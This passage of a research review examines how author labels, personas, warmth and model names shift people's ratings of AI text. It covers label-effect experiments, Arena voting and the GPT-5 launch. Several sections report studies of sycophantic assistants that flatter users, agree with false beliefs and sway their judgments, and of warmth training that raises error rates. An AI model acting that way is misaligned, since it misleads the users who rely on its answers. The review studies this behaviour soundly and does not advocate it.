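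Advice attributed to a physician and an AI together scored no better than advice attributed to an AI alone. This seems to contradict Nahar and colleagues, whose participants judged "human with AI assistance" much as they judged "human", but the descriptions differed. In their second study, Reis and colleagues described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised, which is closer to "AI with human assistance". Nahar's participants treated that label like "AI" and took it to mean that a person had refined the AI's ideas. Readers may care more about who had the ideas than about whether a person checked them.

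Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 questions from the comparison by Ayers and colleagues and varied the real and stated authors separately. Each of the 1,454 participants rated one reply for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Real author | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
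| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Changing the stated author moved the average rating by about 0.3 points, and changing the real author moved it by about 1.0. The chatbot leads by about a point when all replies carry the same label, but by only 0.72 when each carries its true label. By the same calculation, true labels reduce GPT-4o's lead over health professionals in Sun, Wu and colleagues from about 0.23 points to 0.11. In Zhu and colleagues, the texts were so close in quality that true labels changed which was rated higher.

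Ruben and colleagues' estimate of the label effect is less secure than their comparison of the texts. They recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed their checks, including anyone who misidentified the stated author. This left 978 people in the groups told that a physician had replied and 476 in the groups told that a chatbot had. If participants were more likely to fail the checks after seeing the chatbot label, those who remained in the chatbot-label groups may differ from the physician-label groups in other ways. The physicians were also answering strangers on Reddit, and trained coders found their replies much more hurried than the chatbot's, so the chatbot's lead cannot be generalized to doctors writing with time and care.

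Labels also affected ratings in studies of emotional support. Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that participants found identical AI replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies were generally better than human ones at making people feel heard, but the two did equally well when both were accurately labeled.

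### When raters have to guess

A rater who sees no label may still form a belief about the author. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) showed 275 Australians two unlabelled summaries of a medical consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a general practitioner. Of these participants, 70.9 per cent preferred the AI summary and 61.8 per cent found it more empathetic. Only 53.8 per cent correctly identified it as the AI's, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample of this size. Most of those who identified it correctly preferred it, and so did most of those who did not. Yet 42.2 per cent of participants agreed that they would trust a summary less if they suspected an AI had written it.

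This is weak evidence against a label effect. An uncertain guess probably influences a rater less than an explicit statement, and people who distrust AI may guess differently from those who do not. Zhou and colleagues also used only one pair of short texts. The practitioner's summary misspelled the carer's name and left out a word, so the AI's better proofreading could have outweighed a moderate bias. The result does show that what people say about AI in general poorly predicts which text they will choose.

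Raters who can recognise AI writing may behave differently. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 language-technology researchers tried to tell human texts from AI texts in nine languages and were right 87.6 per cent of the time on average. Ten annotators then chose their favourite among a human text and two AI versions, or rejected all three. They generally preferred human writing on the Chinese questions and essays, where they could identify it almost every time. On the Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, which were harder to identify, they chose AI text at least two thirds of the time.

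Wang and colleagues suggest that people favour human work once they recognise it. This label effect is an inference, because the study did not assign recognition at random. Human texts contained more specific names, numbers and places, which could both reveal that a person wrote them and make them better. Recognition did not always lead annotators to prefer the human text. For emotional questions from the same Chinese website, three of four annotators preferred the AI's replies, partly because some of the human ones were mean-spirited.

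### Which tasks show the largest penalty

Among the experiments that used five-point scales, the gap between the human and AI labels was largest for fallacious arguments, at about 0.8 points. It was 0.3 to 0.4 points for empathy (Ruben and colleagues) and for the credibility of nursing advice (Landrum and colleagues), and 0.13 points for trust in health answers (Sun, Wu and colleagues). Labels also had a large effect when participants chose between labelled pairs, most of all for news summaries, though those results are on a different scale. This ranking is rough because the samples and procedures differed. Seeing both labels does not explain the differences in gap size, since participants in the study with the smallest gap saw both.

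The penalty for labelling a text as AI-written has been studied most extensively in creative writing, where it is modest on average. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, changing only what readers believed about the author. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent when readers believed that an AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. Readers also found the writing less authentic, which statistically accounted for at least part of the drop. The same researchers had found no meaningful effect on short stories in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), so a single small study could easily miss the penalty.

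*The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang) combined 30 experiments and found a small negative effect on the credibility of news. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers' assumption that the AI had done all the work. In a smaller study of science posts, with 433 participants, an AI label made accurate posts less credible but often made false ones more credible, according to The Debrief. The study used only eight posts, so this result needs to be replicated, but if it holds, the label makes raters worse at telling true from false.

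Labelling a message as AI-written seems to reduce its persuasiveness little, if at all. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written policy messages that were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The messages were almost equally persuasive in all three conditions. According to Stanford HAI, the experiment had 1,500 US participants and covered four policy topics. Calling the model an "expert" may have helped the AI-labelled messages, because it implies a competence that a plain "AI-generated" label does not.

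## Experiments that change the assistant's persona

Developers usually give an assistant a name, an icon and a way of speaking, and they may describe it as a caring companion or a neutral tool. Some researchers who study these personas change only the presentation around the text, such as the name, picture, gender, professional title or stated motive. Others change the text itself by making the assistant warmer, more confident or more inclined to say "I". Only a change of presentation can reveal a label effect, because an answer with different text may deserve a different rating. Many experiments change both, which leaves the cause of any difference in ratings uncertain.

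### A chatbot with a stated motive

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try a mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. A total of 160 participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the other 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Everyone then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7.

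| Chatbot and rating | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-3: effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 0.019 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 | 0.78 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 | 0.16 |
| ELIZA: effective mental health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 0.41 |

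With GPT-3, the caring description mainly raised ratings of empathy and advice, while the manipulative one mainly lowered trust. Only the differences in trust and empathy remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the twelve questions about the chatbot.

The descriptions did not significantly change ELIZA's ratings on any of the twelve questions. Its scores were already near the bottom of the scale, so a bad description could hardly lower them, but a good one could have raised them. Participants strongly agreed that ELIZA often said things that made no sense, which probably kept them from believing that it had caring motives.

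MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of people told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44 per cent of those told it was manipulative. Grouping GPT-3's users by what they came to believe, instead of by what the researchers told them, widens the gap in trust from 1.3 points to 2.8. A disappointing conversation can itself make a user suspect bad motives, so the larger gap can't be attributed to the description alone.

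Participants also didn't all rate the same text, because each had a live conversation lasting about half an hour. A suspicious user could write colder messages and get colder replies, so the measured effect of expectations includes any changes they caused in the conversation. MIT News describes a feedback loop in both directions, but the evidence for the negative direction is better. When users thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, their messages and its replies both became more negative over time. When they thought it was caring, its replies became more positive on one of two measures of sentiment (p = 0.039) and narrowly missed significance on the other (p = 0.06), while the users' own messages showed no upward trend.

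### Names, avatars, gender and titles

A name and a picture are the most common parts of a persona. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. One version had a human emoji, a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), an informal tone and a varying response speed. The other had a robot emoji, a neutral tone and a steady response speed. The researchers varied warmth separately, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

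Participants who used the version with both the humanlike design and the warmth rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than those who used the plainest version, but no more intelligent or competent. They sent it more messages (d = 0.25), but entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to it in a game with real stakes (d = 0.002). The sample was large enough to rule out a difference in points entrusted of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

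That average may hide opposite reactions in the two countries. Humanlike design increased reported trust among Brazilians, while Japanese participants trusted the named, informal version less when it lacked the added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because only about 100 people per country saw each version. Both the name and the emoji came with a change of tone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either one.

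*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) tested gender labels more cleanly, in an experiment with no text to rate. Its 402 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. A label described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as female, male, non-binary or without a gender. Participants cooperated with the AI 55.0 per cent of the time when its label was female and 40.3 per cent when it was male, with the other two labels in between. The order was the same for partners labelled human, with 62.2 per cent for women and 39.1 per cent for men.

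Some participants trusted female-labelled partners, but others expected them to cooperate and took advantage of it. Among participants who betrayed a female-labelled partner, human or AI, 48.6 per cent had expected that partner to cooperate, compared with 18.4 per cent for male-labelled partners. Bazazi and colleagues found this exploitation most often against female-labelled AI. If participants had been asked only whether their partner seemed cooperative, their answers would not have shown whether they trusted it or took advantage of it.

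Few experiments test professional titles. In Landrum and colleagues' comparison of medical advice, the title "AI nurse" was rated no more credible than the name ChatGPT. More studies test broader roles. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed US adults either a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. In the first study, with 470 people, the companion video made the models seem more humanlike (2.62 out of 7, against 2.15 in the other groups). But people who watched the companion video trusted the models' outputs less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

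### Voices and the word "I"

Some cues change how an answer is delivered but not the information in it. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 US adults a simulated language model's answers to 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and the rest of the wording was the same for everyone. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them.

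The voice raised ratings of accuracy, though the answers were no more accurate. It did not change how trustworthy participants found the system overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" had no general effect on any of these ratings, but it made medication answers seem more accurate and less risky, and made career answers seem less accurate and riskier.

Participants who saw the system as more humanlike also trusted it more, and the correlation was strong. But the voice made the system seem more humanlike without raising overall trustworthiness. Perhaps the correlation arose because people who already trust a system are more likely to see it as humanlike. The voice's effect on human-likeness, under one point on a scale that runs to 25, may also have been too small to affect trust.

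Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, repeated the comparison with 1,530 people from four generations. As before, the voice raised perceived accuracy, and they found no overall effect of "I". The voice therefore has the better-established effect, which evaluators will miss if they show raters only written transcripts.

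Confidence is harder to treat as only a matter of style, because it can indicate whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on assistants that expressed uncertainty. That response is reasonable if the assistant is less likely to be right when it sounds unsure, but it would be a mistake if a developer had made every answer sound equally certain or equally hesitant.

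### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real conversations to be warmer while trying to preserve their content. They trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models on the rewritten answers, and human raters confirmed that the resulting models sounded warmer. The researchers then compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers, including medical questions, trivia and common falsehoods.

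The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief with the question, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests ranged from 4.9 to 8.6. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those tests could miss the problem.

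Training as such did not cause the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers also told two models to be warm through a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. Errors rose again, but less than after warmth training and less consistently.

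Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did not test whether users trust the warm models more. Other experiments suggest that a pleasant manner can win users' approval even when the advice is worse. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), an extroverted advisor gave worse guidance than a conscientious one, yet participants were more interested in using it again. Participants whose preferences both advisors had successfully drawn out also placed more emotional trust in the extroverted one.

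Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, had similar results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than less agreeable ones, trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so many of them seem to have knowingly chosen it for other reasons.

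*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, and participants did not always rate more validating replies as higher quality. Perceived warmth also stopped rising at the higher levels of validation, except in personal conflicts over relationships, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer again. In *CompanionSim* (2026), women found chatbots that behaved like companions less likable, humanlike and trustworthy, while men's ratings did not change significantly. Participants especially disliked claims about a relationship with the user.

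### Reported trust and reliance on advice

Trust questionnaires record people's opinions of a system. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice, and researchers measure it by seeing whether people adopt its answer, follow its recommendation or stake money on it. People can say they trust a system but not rely on it, or the reverse. Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself, since relying on a wrong answer is a mistake.

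Chen and colleagues measured reliance in their second study, with 604 people. After watching the same videos, participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The researchers had written Theta's replies in advance with GPT-4o. Half of the replies were wrong, and half of both the right and the wrong replies contradicted themselves. The videos did not change how often people agreed with Theta, except that people who had watched the machine video agreed less often with self-contradicting replies. The researchers suggest that the machine video's message might help users stay vigilant, but half of the self-contradicting replies were right, so agreeing with them less often does not show that people used the assistant better.

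Everyone saw replies from the same fixed set, so this is a measured effect of presentation on behaviour. But agreement is a noisy measure of reliance, because someone who ignored Theta and guessed would still agree with it half the time. This makes small effects hard to detect. The contrast with reported trust also comes from two different samples, nine months apart.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, measured both outcomes in the same people. They had 2,610 participants discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Each participant saw one of four banners above the chat. One was blank, one said that the chatbot was AI, one warned that it might agree with users who were wrong, and one added to that warning that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.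 The plain AI banner had no detectable effect, presumably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI.

Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Neither significantly changed how much participants thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. They suggest that the chatbot may influence people by making them feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change.

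The gap is less certain than the title implies. The longer warning lowered participants' belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations. This fall was not significant, but it is close to the significant fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. Its confidence interval also includes falls larger than 0.15, the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The evidence is firmer for whether participants said they intended to make amends. The same warning had an effect of −0.01 on this outcome, and the confidence interval excludes a meaningful improvement. The researchers did not check whether participants actually apologised.

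More specific warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that flagged a chatbot's manipulative tactics significantly reduced the shift in participants' beliefs. Their opinions of the chatbot still changed more than their stated willingness to rely on it.

An assistant can get lower ratings than others and still change people's minds. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) discussed topics with assistants that differed in how sycophantic they were. They rated the objective assistant lowest for respect, with an average of 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. But the objective assistant lowered their agreement with the statement under discussion by 0.36 points relative to the baseline assistant.

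Sometimes ratings and decisions diverge simply because the AI and the person give nearly the same advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an AI's advice on a charitable donation more favourably than a person's, but donated about the same amount after either, and after no advice at all. The AI advisors had recommended £36.7 on average and the human advisors £35.9, so preferring the AI's advice had little chance of changing how much participants gave.

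Reported trust can also match behaviour well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied whether an advisor had been helpful earlier. A helpful record made AI advisors more persuasive, and participants also rated them as more reliable and less deceptive. These participants had seen evidence of the advisor's performance. A name, a video or a banner provides much less evidence, and may change what people say about an assistant without changing how they use its answers.

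### Dividing a preference between product and framing

Suppose a rater compares two assistants. Assistant A is warm, has a woman's name and portrait, and comes with a description of its caring motives. Assistant B is plain and has none of these. If the rater prefers A, the preference could come from the content of its answers, the manner in which they are written, or the frame around them. In Bradley-Terry terms, with c for content, m for manner and f for frame,

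log-odds(A beats B) = [c(A) − c(B)] + [m(A) − m(B)] + [f(A) − f(B)]

Blinding removes the difference in f, which is the label term b from the earlier formula. It doesn't remove m, because a warm answer is still warm without the portrait. Both c and m are part of the product, since users receive them every time. But m should count in a ranking of which assistants people enjoy using, and not in a ranking of medical accuracy.

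Evaluators can estimate all three terms by showing the same answers under different conditions. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| What raters see | A's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer in its own frame | 65% | 0.62 |
| Frames swapped | 45% | −0.20 |
| No frames, both answers rewritten in one neutral style | 40% | −0.41 |

Half the difference between the first two rows is the frame's contribution, 0.41. Half their sum is the product's contribution, 0.21, so A would win 55 per cent of unframed comparisons. The last row isolates content, which favours B by 0.41, so A's manner must contribute 0.62. In this example, raters prefer A by almost two to one when the frame favours it, even though B's answers have better content.

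The rewriting has to preserve meaning, and evaluators need to check that it does. It should also preserve mistakes, because errors count against A's content even if training for warmth caused them, as it did in the experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. Treating the frame term as fixed is also a simplification, because the caring description helped GPT-3 but not ELIZA.

These comparisons need finished answers, because in live use the frame also affects the text of the conversation. Evaluators can still measure the frame's total effect in live use by randomising the frames before each conversation begins. They can then show the transcripts, without frames, to a second group of raters to find out how much of that effect came from changes in the conversation.

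## Surveys and public reactions to named and unnamed models

When companies launch or withdraw models, users' praise and complaints provide evidence from people with a real stake in the products. But model names aren't assigned at random outside the laboratory, and a name usually changes together with the model, its price or its audience, so almost every effect of the name has to be inferred.

### The GPT-5 launch and the return of GPT-4o

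OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed its older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, which many people used every day. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost at once. Some users had lost a working routine or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. For others, the loss was closer to that of a companion, and one user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. According to the news site VentureBeat, users described GPT-5 as cold, less creative and "robotic".

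OpenAI soon reversed its removal of GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that the model returned 24 hours after it was removed, while Platformer reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced its return on Sunday, three days after GPT-5 launched. Altman also said that ChatGPT would start to display which model was answering, and OpenAI promised to make GPT-5 warmer.

The backlash against GPT-5 is poor evidence of a label effect, because the product changed along with its name. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive and had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to under 6. The old model had also disappeared without warning, and people may resent losing a choice whatever replaces it. Because the content, tone and name all changed on the same day, we can't tell from the complaints which change people minded.

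### Two blind tests of the same models

Soon after the launch, an anonymous developer known on X as @flowersslop built a website where people could test their preference. It showed unlabelled answers from both models to the same prompt, for 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and then told users which model they had favoured. The developer used a version of GPT-5 without a separate reasoning stage and instructed both models to write short answers with no formatting, because otherwise it would be "too easy to see which one is which".

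VentureBeat found, without giving a count, that a slight majority of users who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5, while a substantial share still preferred GPT-4o. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran a more controlled test in which evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o.

| | Public website | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Anyone who visited | 490 paid, vetted evaluators |
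| Prompts | From creative writing to technical problems | Sensitive advice, venting, casual conversation |
| Answers | Short, without formatting | With each model's usual lists and emoji |
| Source of the result | Scores that users chose to post | 850 conversations |
| Result | "Slight majority" for GPT-5 | 48% GPT-4o, 43% GPT-5, 9% tied |

The website's majority comes from people who posted their results, who may differ from everyone who took the test. If visitors split evenly but those who preferred GPT-5 were 20 per cent more likely to share their score, GPT-5 would win 54.5 per cent of the posted results. The bias could also run the other way, since people who have complained loudly about GPT-5 may not want to announce that they picked it. Individual scores are also noisy. A person with no preference who plays five rounds has a 19 per cent chance of choosing GPT-5 at least four times.

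Surge AI hid the models' names from its evaluators. Each evaluator wrote a prompt and saw two answers labelled "Model A" and "Model B", and Surge randomised the labels in every conversation. But GPT-4o often used emoji, and GPT-5 often closed with a stock offer of further help, so an evaluator who had followed the backlash could have recognised either model by its style. Surge did not report asking evaluators to guess which model was which, so nobody knows how many were still blind when they voted.

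The preference for GPT-4o was also small. With ties counted as half a win, 48 to 43 per cent is a win rate of 52.5 per cent, or a lead of about 17 Elo points. If the 850 conversations were independent, two equally popular models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The phrase "slightly preferred" in Surge's summary of the results is therefore more accurate than the "clear preference" in its conclusion. Surge paid for the study itself, without involving any AI developer. It sells human evaluations, so it benefits from showing that human raters notice things benchmarks miss, but that gives it no evident reason to favour GPT-4o.

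The two results are compatible. Surge left out science and advanced reasoning and asked for the kind of conversation in which GPT-4o's admirers said it excelled. The website covered a wider range and removed the differences in length and formatting that distinguished the models. This improved the blinding but also removed part of what people said they missed, so a GPT-4o loyalist who chose GPT-5 on the website could still have been right about preferring GPT-4o. A few short answers also can't reproduce months of conversation with one assistant.

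Neither test showed raters the names in any condition, so neither measured a label effect. The people who posted angrily about GPT-5 and the people whose blind votes split almost evenly were different groups judging different material, so the gap between their reactions may not reflect prejudice against the new name. The website could have measured the effect by showing a random half of its visitors the same pairs with names attached and swapping the names on some pairs.

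### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users also complain that a model has gotten worse when it hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026) looked for this in 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that the vendor promised not to change and open models with fixed weights, and tracked how voters judged the same pairs from month to month.

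The share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 per cent. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Changes in who voted don't explain the rise, because voters the researchers could follow for a month or longer became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

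The ranking barely changed in 2024, and the stronger model of a pair won the same share of decisive votes at the end of the period as at the start (a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). Rising expectations of AI in general would produce this pattern, because they would apply equally to both answers and cancel out when voters compared them.

However, rising expectations are still an inference. The vote log contains no prompts, only tags for features such as difficulty and subject. Adjusting for these tags hardly changed the trend, but people may have asked harder questions in ways the tags miss. The analysis that came closest to using a fixed set of questions included only frequently repeated prompts. It found a similar rise of 1.61 points, but the standard error of 0.96 was too large to rule out no change. The researchers also did not know which other AI systems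 each voter had used. Voters may have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws.

Every vote was blind, so the study contains no label effect. But it undermines the common practice of inferring one by comparing a named product's ratings before and after some event. If standards are rising, an assistant's satisfaction scores will fall after a rebranding even if nobody cares about the new name. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest tracking unchanged reference models over the same period. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

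### Votes cast with the names visible

Arena's Side by Side mode collects votes from people who know which models they are judging. These votes don't count towards the ranking, but Arena keeps them and the prompts for research. *GenAI Arena* (2024), for images and video, and *3DGen-Bench* (2025), for three-dimensional objects, also offer both named and anonymous battles and use the anonymous ones for their rankings. *3DGen-Bench* also used a separate voting site where voters had to give their real names while the models stayed anonymous.

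The data needed to compare named and anonymous votes therefore exist, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Chiang and colleagues left named votes out of their analysis from Arena's first week. In a copy of the ranking code on Hugging Face, each vote has a field recording whether it was anonymous, and the program drops named votes before calculating scores.

Public releases of Arena data do little to fill the gap. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced 33,000 conversations with the models' names, the full text, the vote and an anonymised user ID. The announcement lists no field for whether voters could see the names. Since July 2025, under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site has shared all the vote data behind its public leaderboard, but that leaderboard never includes votes cast with the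 names visible.

Some researchers may not have studied whether model names affect people's ratings because they assumed there was no effect. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested whether AI judges respond to models' names, but left that test out of its human experiments because people "are not likely to be impacted by the anonymity of model names". The experiments with human and AI labels cast doubt on that assumption, though they did not test competing brands.

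Comparing the two kinds of vote would introduce a serious selection problem, because users in Side by Side mode choose which models to compare. Suppose names have no influence, and model X wins 60 per cent of its battles on programming questions and 45 per cent on everything else. In Battle mode, where 20 per cent of the prompts are about programming, X wins 48 per cent overall. In Side by Side, programmers seek X out, so 70 per cent of its prompts are about programming and it wins 55.5 per cent. An analyst who compared the totals would estimate a label term of 0.30, or about 52 Elo points, when the true value is zero.

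Matching votes by subject would solve this invented case, but it would not account for users who pick a model because they already like its style, or who open Side by Side to confirm a suspicion that a new release is worse. Comparing the same person's votes in both modes would remove stable differences in taste, but people may use the modes for different purposes and vote only when an answer surprises them.

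Arena could avoid the problem without deceiving anyone by revealing the true names in a random fraction of battles, after both answers have appeared but before the vote. The models and prompts would be the same on average with and without names, so any change in the log-odds would be the difference between the two models' label terms. If some voters in the anonymous battles had already recognised the models, the result would understate the effect of a name.

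### Codenamed models and wrong guesses

Developers often release a model under a codename before its launch, partly to compare variants privately and partly to get feedback unaffected by their reputation. Users then try to work out who made it. On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared with no named developer on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how speculation settled on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose next model, V4, was widely expected. DeepSeek's name was unusually influential because its cheap models had set off a worldwide fall in technology shares the year before (RTHK, 2026).

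Several clues suggested that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4. It described itself as a Chinese model, and its training data ended in May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Its advertised size and its capacity for long inputs matched rumours about V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought its reasoning style was probably the strongest signal because reasoning style is "hard to disguise". But Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, judged that it was probably not DeepSeek V4, based on its handling of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and on signs of its architecture.

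Ozkul was right. On 18 March the electronics and car maker Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi*. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher who had worked on R1, led the Xiaomi team. Her background might explain some of the resemblance, but nobody has shown that it does.

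For a week, at least some users judged a Xiaomi model while believing it was DeepSeek's. Feedback on an unnamed model can still be biased if the public gives it another name, possibly a more famous one. The reports don't show how many users believed the rumour or whether it changed anyone's opinion of the answers.

The usage figures can't settle that either. OpenRouter had counted more than 160 billion tokens by Sunday 15 March, and Xiaomi's team later said that the total had passed a trillion and that the model had topped the site's charts. The DeepSeek rumour may have attracted people, but so may the fact that the model was free and accepted very long inputs. Much of the early traffic came from coding tools and automated agents, which send many requests for each decision a person makes. Comparing usage before and after the reveal would not isolate the name's effect, because Xiaomi announced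 a new product at the same time. A cleaner test would have been to ask users to rate saved answers from Hunter Alpha, after telling some that DeepSeek had made the model and others that Xiaomi had.

Other codenames last only briefly. In February 2026 a model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and five days later the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system. Even if the model did not change, people who rated it before and after the confirmation had different information about it.

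### Trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT among Chinese users

Surveys can reach people who would never vote in an arena, and they ask about brands directly. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 adults in mainland China between February and April 2025, soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Respondents used five-point scales to rate both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on cognitive trust (competence and reliability) and affective trust (the feeling that the assistant understands and supports its user).

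| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 3.58 | 3.50 | 0.13 |
| Affective trust | 3.44 | 3.18 | 0.38 |

DeepSeek scored higher than ChatGPT on both the affective and competence measures, though by less than a tenth of a point on competence. Its lead was larger among respondents who had more trust in the Chinese government and its handling of AI. Where that trust was high, DeepSeek's affective score was 3.68 and ChatGPT's was 3.25. Where it was low, the scores were 3.20 and 3.11, and the two products scored almost the same on competence.

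In Huang and colleagues' view, political trust shapes how people judge domestic and foreign AI. The survey is consistent with that idea but can't establish it. Respondents reported their trust in the government and in the assistants at the same time, and something else, such as general attitudes towards foreign companies, could influence both. They had also used the real products, and DeepSeek may have worked better for them in Chinese. Many people in mainland China reach ChatGPT only through workarounds, which could make it seem less dependable however good its answers are.

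The questionnaire may have added to the gap. It presented DeepSeek first, and its introduction mentioned DeepSeek's "strong capabilities" and specialisation in Chinese. Participants needed recent experience of at least one domestic and one international AI product, but not necessarily these two, so some may have rated a product by its reputation.

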